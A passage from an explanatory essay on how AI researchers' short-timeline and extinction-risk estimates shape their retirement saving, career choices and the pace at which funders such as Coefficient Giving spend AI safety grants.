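| David Krueger | Over 50% chance of extinction, possibly within five years | Does not plan for retirement |
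| Adam Gleave | 15% chance of catastrophe or extinction over several decades | Saves more |
| Andreas Kirsch | A disaster on the scale of Covid-19 quite likely within five years without precautions | Unchanged |

Six people cannot represent the field, but they show that a high estimate of the danger does not settle what to do with money. The decision rule helps explain why. Ignoring investment returns, someone with an even chance of living to spend their savings should save a dollar if it would be worth at least twice as much to them in old age as it is now. It easily could be for someone who would otherwise be poor in old age. If extinction came first, the savings would be useless, but spending them earlier would have added little.

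Yampolskiy told Business Insider that if he survived against odds of a thousand to one, he would prefer not to be poor, as Dagens PS's *AI-experten sparar inte till pensionen* reported. Taken literally, those odds mean that saving makes sense only if a dollar would be worth a thousand times as much to him in retirement as it is now. But his estimate covers a century, so his chance of reaching retirement may be much better.

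Gleave has prepared for both cases. He expects AI to make it harder to earn a living, so he saves more and has put part of his money into companies that would profit from AI, including the chip makers Micron and SK Hynix. About half remains in broad share funds. If AI disappoints, he will lose money on the AI shares but will have many working years to earn it back.

Soares is president of MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute. In Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement*, he says of his old Google pension account, "I haven't contributed for a decade." This has already cost him something, since $1,000 invested at the start of that decade would have grown to about $1,630 at 5 per cent a year. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, chose a cheaper precaution in 2023. He told Marketplace that he kept his money out of his pension account so he could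 reach it in an emergency, which meant giving up the account's tax advantages but keeping the savings.

Other decisions are harder to reverse. Krueger has chosen not to have children and has turned down well-paid jobs in the AI industry. He might have refused the jobs even if he expected AI much later, since someone who thinks an industry is dangerous has reason not to work in it.

*AI may be useful, but you still need to save for retirement*, a 2026 opinion column in The Straits Times, argues for saving without assuming that extinction is likely. If AI resembles railways or electricity, the economy will not grow fast enough to replace people's savings. If it cures cancer, people will live longer and need more money, and if it disappoints, share prices may fall for years. The columnist set extinction aside as too unlikely to guide anyone's plans. That argument is weaker because an unlikely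 disaster can be well worth preparing for, although spending a pension early does nothing to prevent one.

### Grants under short timelines

Funders have to decide how quickly to spend as well as what to fund. According to the LessWrong post *we need unhobbled donors*, new organisations need years to earn the trust of policymakers and AI companies, so giving too early is a much smaller mistake than giving too late. On that view, money may be of little use by 2028 or 2029, when there may no longer be time to hire and train people.

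*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents a mathematical model that supports much slower spending. In the model, the best rate of spending never exceeds 5 per cent a year, even with an early date for AGI. A fund that spent 5 per cent of its remaining money each year would still have about 60 per cent after ten years, before any investment returns. According to the post, the model is wrong in its details. It treats all donors as a single group deciding together, but a real donor may expect others with far more money to arrive later, which is a reason to spend sooner.

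Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is one of the largest funders of AI safety. It said in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it was "planning for short timelines specifically". Twelve days after first speaking with Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, it approved $10 million to help him start an institute that would encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

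The grant depends less on AI arriving early than its speed suggests. An institute for mathematicians can still be useful in 2035, so if AI comes late, the main drawback of the haste is missing whatever a longer review would have found. The funder, Coefficient Giving, also had a recent reason to act faster. It was trying to catch up after being slow to act on its view that better AI was making technical safety work more valuable, an admission it repeated in October 2025.

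### What planners can observe now

An important difference from 2000 is that people can now study AI systems that do much of what forecasters once imagined. No such system existed in 2000, so if nothing happened for three years, an observer could not tell whether the work was going well or the idea was wrong. A planner today can decide in advance which test results would be a reason to hurry and which would be a reason to return to slower projects. Researchers can also try their safety methods on real systems, which makes an early start more productive than it was for the Singularity Institute.

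Current AI systems do not establish when transformative AI will arrive, but several forecasters no longer think an early date unlikely. Ord's estimate of one in five came before METR's study of Anthropic in November 2026. If the chance of transformative AI within five years were 60 per cent, the risk of being too late would cut the expected value of a book that takes five years to write by 60 per cent instead of 20.

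The purpose of hurrying has changed too. In 2000, Yudkowsky saw an early date as a reason to speed up AI. Soares expects AI itself to cause the disaster, so he wants governments to halt the training of general-purpose systems. The earlier he expects those systems to become dangerous, the sooner he thinks the halt must come.
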